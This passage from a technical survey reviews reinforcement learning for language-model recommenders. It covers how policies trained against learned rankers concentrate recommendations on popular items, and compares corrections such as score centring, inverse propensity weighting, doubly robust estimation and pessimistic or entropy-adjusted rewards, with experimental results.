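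Lower weights for easy histories are useful because standardised advantages don't shrink as the policy improves. With a reward of 1 for the target and 0 for 15 other candidates, the target's advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, whether the policy ranked it first or last. Fan and colleagues found that with uniform weighting, hit rates peaked and then fell, and the number of distinct valid candidates declined. With $a = 0$, hit rates kept rising. They attribute the difference to overconfidence on easy histories, which leaves beam search with fewer alternatives.

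They tested the parts of their method on two Amazon shopping datasets and on Yelp reviews, with catalogues of 3,452 to 4,852 items.

| Training, HR@10 | Office products | Industrial products | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 15.63% | 13.78% | 4.23% |
| GRPO, reward only for the target | 14.85% | 13.03% | 4.05% |
| GRPO, uncertainty-weighted reward | 15.22% | 13.38% | 4.24% |
| The same, with difficulty weights | 15.79% | 13.49% | 4.54% |
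| Full method | 15.98% | 13.93% | 4.73% |

The uncertainty-weighted reward improves on the simple one on all three datasets but remains about 0.4 points below SFT on the two shopping datasets. Adding difficulty weights improves results further. The full method, which also trains the model to state its confidence in each recommendation, is the only version that beats SFT on all three datasets. It gets about 17 more hits than SFT in 4,861 test cases for office products, 7 more in 4,537 for industrial products and 23 more in 4,698 for Yelp. Another training run could easily change margins this small.

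These experiments didn't use a ranker, so they don't test how the method handles a ranker's errors. The policy's confidence could at most be an indirect guide to those errors, since both models learn from logs shaped by the same exposure. When the policy gives a popular item a high probability, the ranker's score for that item may be accurate, or both models may favour it for the same mistaken reason.

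Zheng and colleagues also use the policy's confidence, but to control the size of updates from a frozen reward model. Their method, Gradient-Bounded Policy Optimization, keeps every sampled code in training and limits how much each one can change the policy. Updates shrink as a favoured code's probability approaches 1 or a penalised code's approaches 0. On public benchmarks, they report competitive accuracy, and more stable training than with the other reinforcement learning methods they tried. The limits don't change the sign of an advantage, so an underestimated target still becomes less probable, though by a limited amount.

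*Noise-corrected GRPO* instead tries to correct the reward. It treats errors as random flips of a right-or-wrong verdict, estimates how often they happen and adjusts the training signal. If a true reward of 0 becomes 1 with probability $\rho_0$ and a true 1 becomes 0 with probability $\rho_1$, the usual unbiased estimate from an observed reward $r'$ is

$$\hat r = \frac{r' - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}.$$

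If every candidate has the same flip rates, this formula only shifts and rescales the rewards in a group, and GRPO's standardisation cancels both changes. To account for exposure bias, the formula would need different rates for different users and items. Engineers would need accurate feedback on rarely shown items to estimate those rates, but the log contains very little of it.

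## Concentration of recommendations on fewer items

AdaGRPO's gate checks the ranker's scores one history at a time, so an item that the ranker scores too high for nearly everyone can pass repeatedly. As the item gains probability in thousands of histories, many users start getting the same recommendations, a pattern visible only when comparing recommendations across histories.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, measured this effect and looked for the part of the score that causes it. They used Amazon review data on beauty products (7,819 items and 15,750 test users) and sports goods (10,052 items and 19,679 test users). For the policy, they trained one version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter language model, to generate Semantic IDs and another to generate Atomic IDs, which give each item a single unique code.

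The reward was the raw score from SASRec, a small network that predicts a user's next item from the previous ones. SASRec is a collaborative-filtering model, meaning that it learns from patterns of interaction between users and items. The researchers trained it on the same histories as the policy and froze it, then ran GRPO for 400 steps with 16 candidates per history.

### Fewer items in first place

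Li and colleagues' main measure is the number of distinct items that the policy ranks first for at least one test user. They also report coverage, the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one user's top ten, and the Gini coefficient of those appearances. The Gini coefficient is 0 if every item appears equally often and close to 1 if a few items account for almost all appearances. These measures are proxies for exposure, since nobody saw the recommendations.

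On Beauty with Semantic IDs, GRPO reduced the number of distinct first-place items from 1,317 to 837. HR@10 went from 8.51% to 8.43%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant in any of the three training runs. On Sports, the number fell from 840 to 169, and HR@10 fell from 4.73% to 4.18%. With Atomic IDs, the number of distinct first-place items fell by 37% on Beauty and 64% on Sports.

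The hit rate can stay almost the same when recommendations become concentrated on fewer items. Suppose every user has a 3% chance of choosing the same popular item next and a 2.9% chance of choosing a personal favourite. Ranking the popular item first for everyone, instead of each user's favourite, barely changes the hit rate but replaces thousands of different first-place items with one.

The scorer, SASRec, doesn't itself recommend the same few items to everyone. When Li and colleagues used it to rank the whole catalogue directly, it put 3,407 distinct items first on Beauty and 1,356 on Sports. The policy trained on its scores recommended a much less varied set of items than either SASRec or the original policy.

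SASRec was also less accurate than the policy it supervised. Its direct rankings had an HR@10 of 6.95% on Beauty and 3.81% on Sports, both below the policy's starting values with Semantic IDs. Companies usually hope a production ranker will be more accurate than the policy, so the accuracy results may be worse here than with a stronger ranker.

### The item's average and the remainder

The researchers split each score into two parts:

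$$r(u,i) = m(i) + \varepsilon(u,i), \qquad m(i) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,[\,r(u,i)\,].$$

Here $u$ is a user's history, $m(i)$ is item $i$'s average score over the training histories, and the remainder $\varepsilon(u,i)$ is the user's score for the item minus that average. Suppose a shampoo averages 6 and a beard oil averages 3. If the shampoo scores 6 for a particular customer and the beard oil scores 5, their remainders are 0 and +2. The shampoo ranks first for this customer by full score, but the beard oil ranks first by remainder.

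Li and colleagues then trained separate policies on each part. With Semantic IDs, the policy trained on the average alone ranked only 32 distinct items first on Beauty and 15 on Sports, while the policy trained on the remainder alone ranked 1,830 and 699. They also varied the weight of the average while keeping the remainder fixed. On Beauty, the number of distinct first-place items fell from 1,349 at half weight to 837 at normal weight and 358 at double weight. The same pattern held in all four combinations of dataset and coding scheme, which is good evidence that the average contributes to the concentration.

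Ranking items by their average score alone, the same way for every user, gives an HR@10 of only 1.30% on Beauty and 1.93% on Sports, so most of the information that makes SASRec accurate is in the rest of the score. GRPO still responds strongly to the average because it differs between candidates, and subtracting the group mean doesn't remove those differences.

A likely reason is that an item's average score is easier to learn than the remainder. An item with a high average is pushed up in most of the groups where it appears, and the policy can follow that push by making the item more probable for everyone. The remainder averages zero over users, so it pushes the item up for some and down for others, and the policy can follow it only by learning to tell those users apart. The policy also compares only its own 16 candidates, which may not include the more unusual items that the scorer rates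 highly.

A small number of items account for much of the effect. Li and colleagues tried a correction that lowers only the highest averages to a cap. Capping the top 1% of items (79 items on Beauty) recovered 27% to 44% of the variety gained by removing every average, and capping the top 10% recovered 63% to 77%.

### Ruling out other causes

GRPO could narrow the recommendations regardless of the reward. To test this, the researchers gave each candidate a random reward, and the number of distinct items ranked first stayed within 21 of its starting value in every setting. They also tried a rule reward that needs no scorer. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) describes this design, which combines a reward for matching the target with larger penalties for the wrong candidates to which the policy assigns the highest probability. The rule reward raised the number of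 distinct items ranked first on Beauty and lowered it by at most 13% on Sports.

However, *Towards Sample-Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Recommendation* (2026) reports that policies can collapse onto a few items even without a learned reward. This can happen when GRPO uses a simple hit-or-miss reward and the policy keeps generating the same candidates. Li and colleagues use a randomised beam search that avoids repeated candidates, which may prevent this problem with their rule reward.

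The usual safeguards made little difference. Making the KL penalty ten times as strong changed the number of first-place items by at most about 23. Dr.GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, raised the number on Beauty with Semantic IDs from 837 to 956 but lowered it on Sports from 169 to 155. Li and colleagues also tried standardising each user's scores over the whole catalogue and clipping extreme values. GRPO cancels the standardising, so only the clipping could have had an effect.

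### Two corrections and a popularity penalty

Per-item centring removes an estimate of the average from the reward:

$$r_{\text{centred}}(u,i) = r(u,i) - \hat m(i).$$

To calculate $\hat m(i)$, engineers score the whole catalogue for a sample of training histories before reinforcement learning begins. Li and colleagues used 4,000 histories, but 500 gave almost the same result on Beauty (1,823 first-place items instead of 1,830).

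Centring still favours items whose scores vary widely between users. Suppose one item's remainders have a standard deviation of 1 and another's have a standard deviation of 4. The second will more often have the highest remainder in a group. Per-item standardisation corrects for this by dividing by the item's own standard deviation $\hat\sigma(i)$ over the sampled histories:

$$r_{\text{std}}(u,i) = \frac{r_{\text{centred}}(u,i)}{\max\{s_0,\ \hat\sigma(i)\}}.$$

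The floor $s_0$ prevents the correction from greatly magnifying tiny differences in an item whose score hardly varies. The researchers set it at the tenth percentile of the items' standard deviations, but using other floors, or none, also gave more variety than centring.

A popularity penalty is a simpler alternative that uses interaction counts:

$$r_{\text{pen}}(u,i) = r(u,i) - \lambda\, q(i),$$

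where $q(i)$ is the item's popularity rank on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The table gives the number of distinct first-place items and then HR@10, with $\lambda = 3$ for the penalty.

| Reward | Beauty, Semantic IDs | Beauty, Atomic IDs | Sports, Semantic IDs | Sports, Atomic IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 1,317; 8.51% | 857; 8.99% | 840; 4.73% | 463; 4.87% |
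| Full score | 837; 8.43% | 544; 8.88% | 169; 4.18% | 168; 4.96% |
| Popularity penalty | 1,377; 8.52% | 729; 9.02% | 349; 4.47% | 214; 5.04% |
| Centred score | 1,830; 8.13% | 829; 9.04% | 699; 4.33% | 266; 5.06% |
| Standardised score | 1,915; 8.18% | 874; 9.03% | 1,652; 4.64% | 366; 5.13% |
| Rule reward, no scorer | 1,659; 8.76% | 953; 9.25% | 788; 4.95% | 406; 5.01% |

Compared with the full score, centring multiplies the number of distinct items ranked first by 1.5 to 4.1, and standardisation multiplies it by 1.6 to 9.8. The largest gain is on Sports with Semantic IDs, where the full score had done the most damage. Centring still leaves fewer distinct items ranked first than SFT in three of the four settings, so the average it subtracts can't be the only cause of the concentration.

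The popularity penalty looks weaker than centring, but part of the difference may come from how strongly each was applied. Li and colleagues tried only $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 3$ for the penalty. With Semantic IDs, removing half the average gives results close to those of the stronger penalty. It yields 1,349 first-place items and an HR@10 of 8.50% on Beauty, and 364 items and 4.56% on Sports.

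### Gains and losses in accuracy

On Beauty with Semantic IDs, centring increases variety but lowers HR@10 by 0.30 points compared with the full score, a statistically significant loss in every run. Both corrections also have significantly lower HR@10 than the SFT policy. In the other three settings, both corrections are more accurate than the full score, although on Sports with Semantic IDs neither returns to the starting accuracy.

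With Semantic IDs, removing half the average gives a higher hit rate on both datasets than removing all of it, so some of the average seems to help predict what users choose next.

The rule reward is hard to beat with either correction. It has a higher hit rate than the standardised score in three of the four settings, and on Beauty with Atomic IDs it also has more first-place items. The comparison with Semantic IDs isn't exact, because the researchers used a higher learning rate for the rule reward than for the others. Catalogues this small also favour the rule reward, because the candidates include the target more often.

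Overall hit rates hide a shift between groups of users. Li and colleagues separately examined users whose target item falls in the middle three-fifths of the catalogue by popularity. These users make up about 40% of each test set.

| HR@10 for middling targets | Beauty, Semantic IDs | Beauty, Atomic IDs | Sports, Semantic IDs | Sports, Atomic IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.46% | 3.96% | 1.23% | 0.97% |
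| Full score | 3.15% | 2.84% | 0.54% | 0.51% |
| Centred score | 3.92% | 3.73% | 1.14% | 0.65% |
| Standardised score | 4.01% | 3.88% | 1.49% | 0.77% |

With the full score, these users lose 9% to 56% of their hits. On Beauty with Atomic IDs, their hit rate falls by 1.12 points while the overall rate falls by 0.11, so the remaining users must have gained about 0.6 points. Standardisation gives users with targets of middling popularity 1.3 to 2.8 times as many hits as the full score does. On Beauty, it reduces hits for users with popular targets. With Semantic IDs, for example, their HR@10 falls from 15.56% to 14.16%.

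### Other scorers

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other scorers because SASRec is not a click-prediction ranker of the kind that JD.com uses. One of the three was a small network that predicts whether an item belongs with a given history. With Semantic IDs and this network's full score, only 281 items ever ranked first on Beauty and 43 on Sports. Standardisation raised these counts to 1,804 and 1,095, and raised HR@10 from 7.02% to 7.66% on Beauty and from 3.52% to 4.29% on Sports.

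All four scorers reduced variety in all four settings, and both corrections always restored some of it. Two other language models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on Beauty. The click-prediction network is a rough substitute for a production ranker because its negative examples were random catalogue items, four for each positive example, rather than items that users saw and ignored.

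Variety can't be the only aim, because random recommendations would do very well on all the exposure measures. On Sports with Semantic IDs, standardising the scores of a two-tower model, which represents the user and the item separately, raised the number of different items ranked first from 412 to 3,079 but lowered HR@10 from 4.75% to 3.92%.

### Concentration before reinforcement learning

Restoring the variety of the SFT policy is also a modest goal, because that policy already favours popular items. In *Echoes in Filter Bubble*, Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied generative recommenders without a learned reward and divided each catalogue into the most popular 20% of items and the other 80%. In one comparison, LC-Rec recommended popular items 24,212 times and the rest 560 times. Using a larger language model didn't solve the problem.

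They attribute this to two features of these systems. The supervised loss lowers the probability of a rare item's codes whenever another item is the target, and step-by-step generation makes a rare item compete with popular ones at several codes. If the model overweights a popular item's code by a factor of 1.5 at each of three steps, it overweights the item by a factor of about 3.4 overall. *Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking* (2026) measured an average amplification of 246% for the most popular group of codes and found that it gets worse at later codes.

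Yin and colleagues' argument about the loss is incomplete. They drop the upward pushes that a rare code gets when it belongs to the target. With those included, the average push on a code is proportional to

$$p_{\text{data}}(c \mid x) - \pi_\theta(c \mid x),$$

which is zero once the policy gives code $c$ its true frequency after history $x$. A model with enough data and capacity would therefore not underestimate rare items. It could still recommend popular ones too often, because it shows each user only the likeliest items.

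Their remedy assigns codes to popular items first, then gives each rare item the codes of the most similar popular item plus a few of its own, so the two compete at only one step. An extra loss penalises similar popular items when the target is rare. Hit rates for rare items were on average 64% higher than those of three standard systems, but the overall hit rate was about 7% lower than LC-Rec's. Much of the concentration in Li and colleagues' policies may therefore have come from supervised training and the item codes, which a corrected reward doesn't change.

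### Past exposure or real appeal

A high item average could come from past exposure or from many people liking the item. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) recommends treating popularity bias as a property of the recommendations, separate from its possible causes. Li and colleagues' experiments identify which component of the score concentrates recommendations, but not where that component came from, because Amazon's reviews don't record what users were shown.

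On a logarithmic scale, the number of interactions explains 38% of the variation in SASRec's item averages on Beauty and 67% on Sports. This doesn't settle the question either, because interactions depend on both exposure and appeal. Researchers often use popularity to estimate exposure when they have no record of it. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting*, warn that such estimates tend to be too low for rare items.

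The earlier model of missing feedback, in which the chance of an interaction is proportional to the exposure probability $\theta$ times the relevance probability $\gamma$, shows why the scores alone can't separate exposure from appeal. SASRec learns to predict the next item out of the whole catalogue, so a perfectly fitted version would give the score

$$r(u,i) = \log\theta(u,i) + \log\gamma(u,i) + c(u),$$

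where $c(u)$ is the same for all of a user's candidates and cancels in GRPO. Centring subtracts the item's average of $\log\theta$ and its average of $\log\gamma$ together.

If two items are equally relevant but one had fifty times the exposure, as in the earlier example, their scores differ by $\log 50$, or about 3.9, and centring rightly removes the difference. But centring also removes differences that reflect real appeal. If the platform showed two items equally often, and one is relevant to 3% of users and the other to 30%, centring removes the difference of about 2.3 between their scores. Centring does not remove exposure bias that varies between users. If a shop showed beard oil only to men, men's scores for it would still be too high compared with women's.

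Experiments with known exposure suggest that popularity can be a very poor guide to appeal. In *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, Cañamares and Castells (2018) had about 1,000 people each listen to around 100 music tracks from a random set of about 1,000. Each person said whether they liked each track and whether they had heard it before. To imitate an ordinary log, Cañamares and Castells kept only the ratings of tracks that people already knew, then ranked the tracks by number of likes.

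Ranking tracks by the number of likes looked good when Cañamares and Castells tested it on more ratings of familiar tracks. On ratings of randomly assigned tracks, it did slightly worse than a random order. Ranking by the share of listeners who liked a track did better than ranking by the number of likes. In a simulation where people's chance of knowing a track depended only on whether they would like it, ranking by the number of likes worked well. The value of an item average thus depends on how users found the items, which may differ a lot between a music service and a shop.

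Other evidence suggests that popularity can be a sign of quality. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (2022) cites a study of Reddit and Hacker News in which an article's popularity was a fairly strong indicator of the votes it would have received with equal exposure. But it also cites an experiment with an artificial music market, where the same songs could be ranked very differently once people saw each other's choices. *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil* (2021) found that average ratings often rise with popularity, although people mostly rate things they chose themselves.

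A direct test of Li and colleagues' item averages would need a log that includes random exposure. *KuaiRand* (2022) provides one from Kuaishou, which inserted random videos into users' normal feeds for two weeks. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) uses these insertions as test data because click rates in the normal feed depend on both a video's appeal and which users the recommender shows it to.

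Researchers could train a scorer on KuaiRand's normal recommendations, calculate each video's average score and compare it with the video's click rate when inserted at random. Centring, which subtracts each video's average score, would discard useful information if the averages mostly follow those click rates, but would remove exposure bias if they follow past exposure. Engineers could also subtract only the part of the average that the random click rates don't explain.

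The data would support a rough version of this test. *When Category Means Move* (2026) counts 893,793 random showings of 5,672 videos in one section of the app, or about 158 per video. For a video with a 20% click rate, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, which is too imprecise to rank similar videos but good enough to compare large groups of them. The dataset doesn't record a video's position in the feed or which video it replaced, and its normal recommendations cover only videos from the random pool.

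## Debiased and pessimistic rankers

Centring corrects a ranker's scores after training. Engineers can also debias the ranker during training, usually by reweighting the logged impressions. Another method, known as pessimism, estimates how uncertain each score is and lowers the most uncertain ones. Debiasing gives rarely shown items more influence on the ranker, while pessimism lowers their rewards.

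### Inverse propensity weighting

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) weights each logged showing by how unlikely it was. If $\ell_i(\phi)$ is the ranker's loss on showing $i$, the weighted loss is

$$\hat L_{\text{IPS}}(\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{q(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)}\,\ell_i(\phi),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the logging policy and $q$ is the mix of items on which the ranker should be accurate. The logging policy shows item $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y \mid x)$, so the expected loss for a user is

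$$\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\,\ell_\phi(x,y) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\ell_\phi(x,y).$$

The propensity cancels, so the estimate is unbiased. Setting $q$ to the new policy $\pi_\theta$ gives exactly the loss that matters for a reward model. Most work on recommendation instead treats all items equally, so the weight is proportional to $1/\pi_0$.

Weighting by $1/\pi_0$ gives an item with a propensity of 0.01 a weight of 100, because each showing also represents 99 similar requests on which users saw something else. In 2,000 requests the item appears about 20 times, and the weights make those 20 showings count as 2,000 without adding any information. If users click on the item 5% of the time, the standard error of its estimated click rate is still 4.9 percentage points, and a single chance click counts as 100 clicks.

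The effective sample size measures this loss of precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If a log shows one item 9,900 times and another 100 times, weighting the two items equally gives an effective sample size of about 396. The log is therefore about 25 times longer than a balanced log with the same precision, which matches the factor from Ge and colleagues' theorem earlier.

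Mykhaylov and colleagues argue that reweighting helps by countering underfitting, because it spreads a too-simple model's errors evenly over the items. The earlier ranker, which couldn't tell students from pensioners, predicted 9.6% for everyone. Counting each showing to a pensioner 19 times as heavily lowers that prediction to 6%, which is right for an even mix of the two groups but still three times the true rate for pensioners.

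Search engineers apply the same idea to position. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (Gupta, 2025) describes methods that weight clicks to correct for how rarely users notice the lower results. If users examine a slot 10% of the time, each click there counts ten times, so the estimate for the earlier item with a 3% click rate near the bottom of the page rises to its true relevance of 0.3.

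### Tiny, missing and unknown propensities

Many production systems show the top-scored items every time, so nearly all propensities are close to 1 or 0. Reweighting cannot recover an item that never appears in the log. Adding a little randomness to what is shown makes the estimator unbiased, but its variance is then too high for it to be useful. For example, an item with a propensity of one in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 requests, and a single appearance would get a weight of one million.

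A common fix is to cap the weights. With a cap of 10, the item with a propensity of 0.01 has a tenth of the influence it should have, so the bias returns for the items that most needed correcting. Self-normalisation divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights, which reduces the variance of an estimate of a policy's performance but adds a small bias. It doesn't help a ranker trained with fixed weights, because dividing the whole loss by a constant leaves its minimum in the same place.

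*Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* reports that weighted training beat unweighted training on film ratings, and that a penalty on extreme weights made early training more stable. But the researchers simulated the exposure and also used propensity weights to evaluate the results, so the study tested weighting under favourable conditions.

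A company usually has to estimate its propensities, because several models and business rules chose what users saw. The same estimation error changes the weight more when the propensity is small. Estimating 0.51 instead of 0.50 barely changes the weight, but estimating 0.02 instead of 0.01 halves it. Propensities also change with promotions and new releases. Huang and colleagues argue that fixed weights can therefore count new items too heavily and trending items too lightly.

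The method estimates exposure over time without an exposure log, so it has to invent examples of exposure. It assumes, among other things, that the system probably also showed items similar to the one the user clicked. That is plausible for a recommender that promotes related products together, but the click log has no exposure data to confirm it.

Propensities must also account for everything that affected both exposure and response. If the shop that promotes umbrellas on rainy days doesn't record the weather, it might estimate a propensity of 0.3 for every day, although the true propensity is 1 on rainy days and 0 on sunny days. The weights then scale up the rainy-day clicks, and the ranker still predicts a high click rate for sunny days.

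### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation adds a second model, which guesses the ranker's loss on every item, including items the user never saw. The weights then apply only to the difference between the observed loss and the guess $\hat\ell$:

$$\hat L_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_y q(y \mid x_i)\,\hat\ell(x_i,y) + \frac{q(y_i \mid x_i)}{\hat p(y_i \mid x_i)}\big(\ell_i - \hat\ell(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big],$$

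where $\hat p$ is the estimated propensity. Taking the expectation over what the logging policy shows and subtracting the true loss gives the estimator's bias for one user:

$$\sum_y q(y \mid x)\Big(\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\hat p(y \mid x)} - 1\Big)\big(\ell(x,y) - \hat\ell(x,y)\big).$$

Each term is the error in the propensity times the error in the guessed loss, so it is zero if either error is zero. Suppose the true loss on an item is 0.30, the guess is 0.20, and the estimated propensity is twice the true one. The item's loss is then estimated 0.05 too low, compared with 0.15 too low under plain IPS.

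For an item that the old system never showed, $\pi_0$ is zero and the first bracket equals −1, so the whole error in the guess remains. The estimator then depends entirely on a model's guess about an item with no feedback, which is the problem it was meant to solve. For rarely shown items, even a good guess leaves substantial variance, because no model can predict which showing will lead to a click. If the ranker correctly predicts a click rate of 5%, its average log loss is about 0.2, but its loss on a showing that produces a click is 3.0. A weight of 100 turns the difference of 2.8 into 280.

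Replacing losses with clicks in the same formula gives an estimate of how many clicks a new policy would get. For this use, Gupta unifies the IPS, self-normalised and doubly robust estimators by treating each as subtracting a baseline before applying the weights. Gupta then derives the baseline that minimises the variance.

### Weights for a policy that keeps changing

Reinforcement learning keeps changing the candidates that the ranker must score, so weights calculated before training begins match only the starting policy.

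Suppose two items make up 99% and 1% of the log, and the policy starts by proposing them 98% and 2% of the time. The weights $\pi_\theta/\pi_0$ are then 0.99 and 2, and 10,000 logged showings have an effective sample size of about 9,900. If training moves the policy to 60% and 40%, the correct weights become 0.61 and 40, and the effective sample size drops to about 610. A ranker frozen at the start would have been trained with little weight on the second item, yet its score for that item now determines two-fifths of the rewards.

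Engineers could retrain the ranker with new weights after each round of policy training. But the new ranker would give different scores, which would change the policy again, and each move away from the logging policy would leave fewer effective examples to learn from. Equal weights for all items don't depend on the policy, but they make the ranker use capacity on items that the policy may never generate. In a set-up like Chen and colleagues', where every candidate in a group counts equally, the weights should reflect how often an item enters a group instead of its probability under the policy.

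### Lowering uncertain scores

Pessimism leaves the log as it is and targets the selection of overestimates, which Mykhaylov and colleagues call the optimizer's curse. A pessimistic reward model replaces its best estimate $\mu$ with a lower confidence bound,

$$r_{\text{LCB}}(x,y) = \mu(x,y) - \kappa\, s(x,y),$$

where $s$ is the uncertainty of the estimate and $\kappa$ sets how cautious the score is. If the uncertainty is the same for every candidate in a rollout group, the penalty cancels in GRPO. It changes the update only when the log contains more evidence about some candidates than others, as it does after uneven exposure.

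$\kappa$ is hard to choose because a value large enough to stop the most overrated unfamiliar item from winning also pushes typical unfamiliar items far below equally good familiar ones. In the earlier group of 25 familiar and 25 unfamiliar candidates of equal quality, the ranker's errors had standard deviations of 0.5 and 4 percentage points, and the best-scored unfamiliar item's score was about 8 points too high. With $\kappa = 1$, its score is still almost 4 points too high, and it still wins. Removing its advantage takes a $\kappa$ of about 2, or about 2.8 with 256 candidates of each kind. But $\kappa = 2$ lowers every unfamiliar item's score by 8 points and every familiar item's by 1.

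Shrinking uncertain scores towards the average, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula does, is gentler, and it also raises the scores of unfamiliar items that are far below average. If the assumptions behind the shrinkage are right, ranking by the shrunken scores gives the highest expected number of clicks, and any further pessimism only lowers that number. Pessimism protects against wrong assumptions, such as that an item has average appeal when the old system avoided it for good reason.

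Large neural rankers rarely provide $s$ directly, so engineers train several and measure how much their scores differ. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes an e-commerce system with three reward models that score whole lists of items. Each model starts from different random parameters and trains on different batches of the log. The reward for clicks, orders and sales value is the average score minus 0.01 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is half the average score, this penalty lowers the reward by only 0.5%, so any benefit probably comes mainly from averaging the three models. The paper compares one model with three, which doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, and it describes the score as a heuristic with no statistical guarantee.

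They also point out that an ensemble can't correct a bias that all its members share. Five decision trees trained on the earlier log of shoe clicks would all predict the same click rate for the €120 pair, so their disagreement would be zero even though they have no evidence about that pair. Adding a linear model, which predicts a different rate, would reveal the uncertainty.

Gupta applies pessimism to the performance of a whole ranking policy instead of to individual scores. The method optimises a lower bound on the new policy's usefulness, aiming to do at least as well as the system already in production. This guarantee depends on a model of how users click and can fail if they behave differently. A second method, proximal ranking policy optimization, is designed to stay safe even then.

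### The cost to rarely shown items

Pessimism lowers scores that are based on little evidence, whether they were too high or too low. In the earlier four-candidate group, the underestimated target had an advantage of −0.40. If the uncertainty is 0.05 for the target and 0.01 for the other items, then with $\kappa = 1$ the target's advantage falls to −0.74, while the overestimated popular item's advantage stays at +1.72. The policy then recommends the target even less, so the next log contains less feedback on it.

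Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured this conflict in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*. The Matthew effect is the tendency for popular items to become more popular at the expense of the rest. The researchers trained click and viewing models on ordinary Kuaishou logs, used these models as rewards for recommendation policies, and tested the policies on simulated users.

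One simulation used KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 people each watched nearly all of 3,327 videos, so the researchers could look up the true response to almost any recommendation. The reward was viewing time divided by the video's length. A simulated user left after 30 videos, or earlier if the policy repeated a category within a short window. The table also shows the share of recommendations that came from dominant categories, which are the 12 of 31 categories that covered 80% of the items in the training data.

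| Reward used in training | Reward per video | Videos per session | Dominant categories | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward | 0.770 | 15.6 | 36.2% | 12.04 |
| Ranker trained with IPS | 0.767 | 16.7 | 21.5% | 12.83 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 0.892 | 12.8 | 47.9% | 11.43 |
| Uncertainty penalty and entropy bonus | 0.767 | 26.7 | 37.9% | 20.49 |

The uncertainty penalty raised the reward per video by 16%, so the policy chose videos that people watched for longer. It also raised the share of videos from dominant categories by nearly 12 percentage points and shortened sessions by about a fifth. Total reward fell slightly, but by less than the spread in the results.

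The size of the loss depends on the simulation, because its rule for ending sessions directly penalizes repetition. Gao, Zhang and colleagues justify the rule with logs from Kuaishou and the music service Last.fm, where people who encountered more repetition were generally less likely to return the next day, even among equally active users. This is a correlation, however, and people who already plan to leave may browse more narrowly. The measure also tracks popular categories, so it could miss a policy that neglects rare videos within them.

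On a second simulation, built from the random showings in KuaiRand, the uncertainty penalty changed little. The dominant categories' share rose from 30.6% to 34.3%, and the total reward stayed at 10.93. IPS cut the total to 3.63 and halved the reward per video, which the researchers attribute to its high variance. Its recommendations were the least concentrated of the four methods on both datasets, so wide exposure alone does not indicate a good reward.

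### An entropy bonus and its limits

The last row of the table is the researchers' own method, DORL, which adds a bonus to the pessimistic reward:

$$r'(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda_1\, U(x,y) + \lambda_2\, H(x).$$

$U$ is the uncertainty and $H$ measures how varied the old system's choices were after similar histories. To estimate $H$, the algorithm finds places in the log where users had just seen the same few items, in any order, and counts which items the system showed next. The more varied those items were, the larger the bonus.

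This bonus rewards a policy for steering users towards situations where the log contains varied feedback. On KuaiRec, it made sessions about twice as long as with the uncertainty penalty alone, but eliminated that penalty's gain in reward per video. On KuaiRand, it raised total reward by only 8%, from 10.93 to 11.85. The researchers tuned every method in the same simulations, so the results may be better than they would be on new data.

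In the version of GRPO described here, the bonus would cancel, because every candidate in a rollout group has the same history $x$. DORL avoids this by optimising rewards over a whole session, in which each recommendation changes the history for later ones. A single-step system would have to calculate the bonus from the history with each candidate added.

### More accurate rewards and other penalties

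*ROLeR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) kept the entropy bonus but replaced the ranker's reward with the average feedback from the most similar users in the log. Its uncertainty penalty is the average distance to those users, so someone with unusual tastes gets lower rewards. As the formula is written, this distance depends on the user and not on the item, so the penalty doesn't mark down rarely shown items but also can't single out overestimated ones.

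On KuaiRec, ROLeR reached a total reward of 33.25, compared with 20.49 for DORL and 36.75 for a policy trained on the true rewards. Most of the gain came from the more accurate rewards. An improved version of DORL scored 24.43. With only the new rewards, its total rose to 30.74, and with only the new penalty, it fell to 23.45. With both, it reached 33.25.

Some of the concentration on dominant categories in these tests matched what users wanted. ROLeR took 44.4% of its recommendations from those categories, more than DORL did, and the policy trained on true rewards took 55.9%. ROLeR relies on similar users, so it has little to learn from when almost nobody has seen a video. KuaiRec suits it unusually well because the training log covers 16% of all user-video pairs. On KuaiRand, where the log covers 0.7%, ROLeR's lead over DORL was much smaller, at 13.46 to 11.85.

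Later work has looked for measures of uncertainty that require less computation or do less harm. *Reward Balancing Revisited* (2025) samples several predictions from one diffusion model, a kind of model that turns random noise into an output, and uses their variance to measure uncertainty instead of training an ensemble. It adds a separate penalty to encourage diversity.

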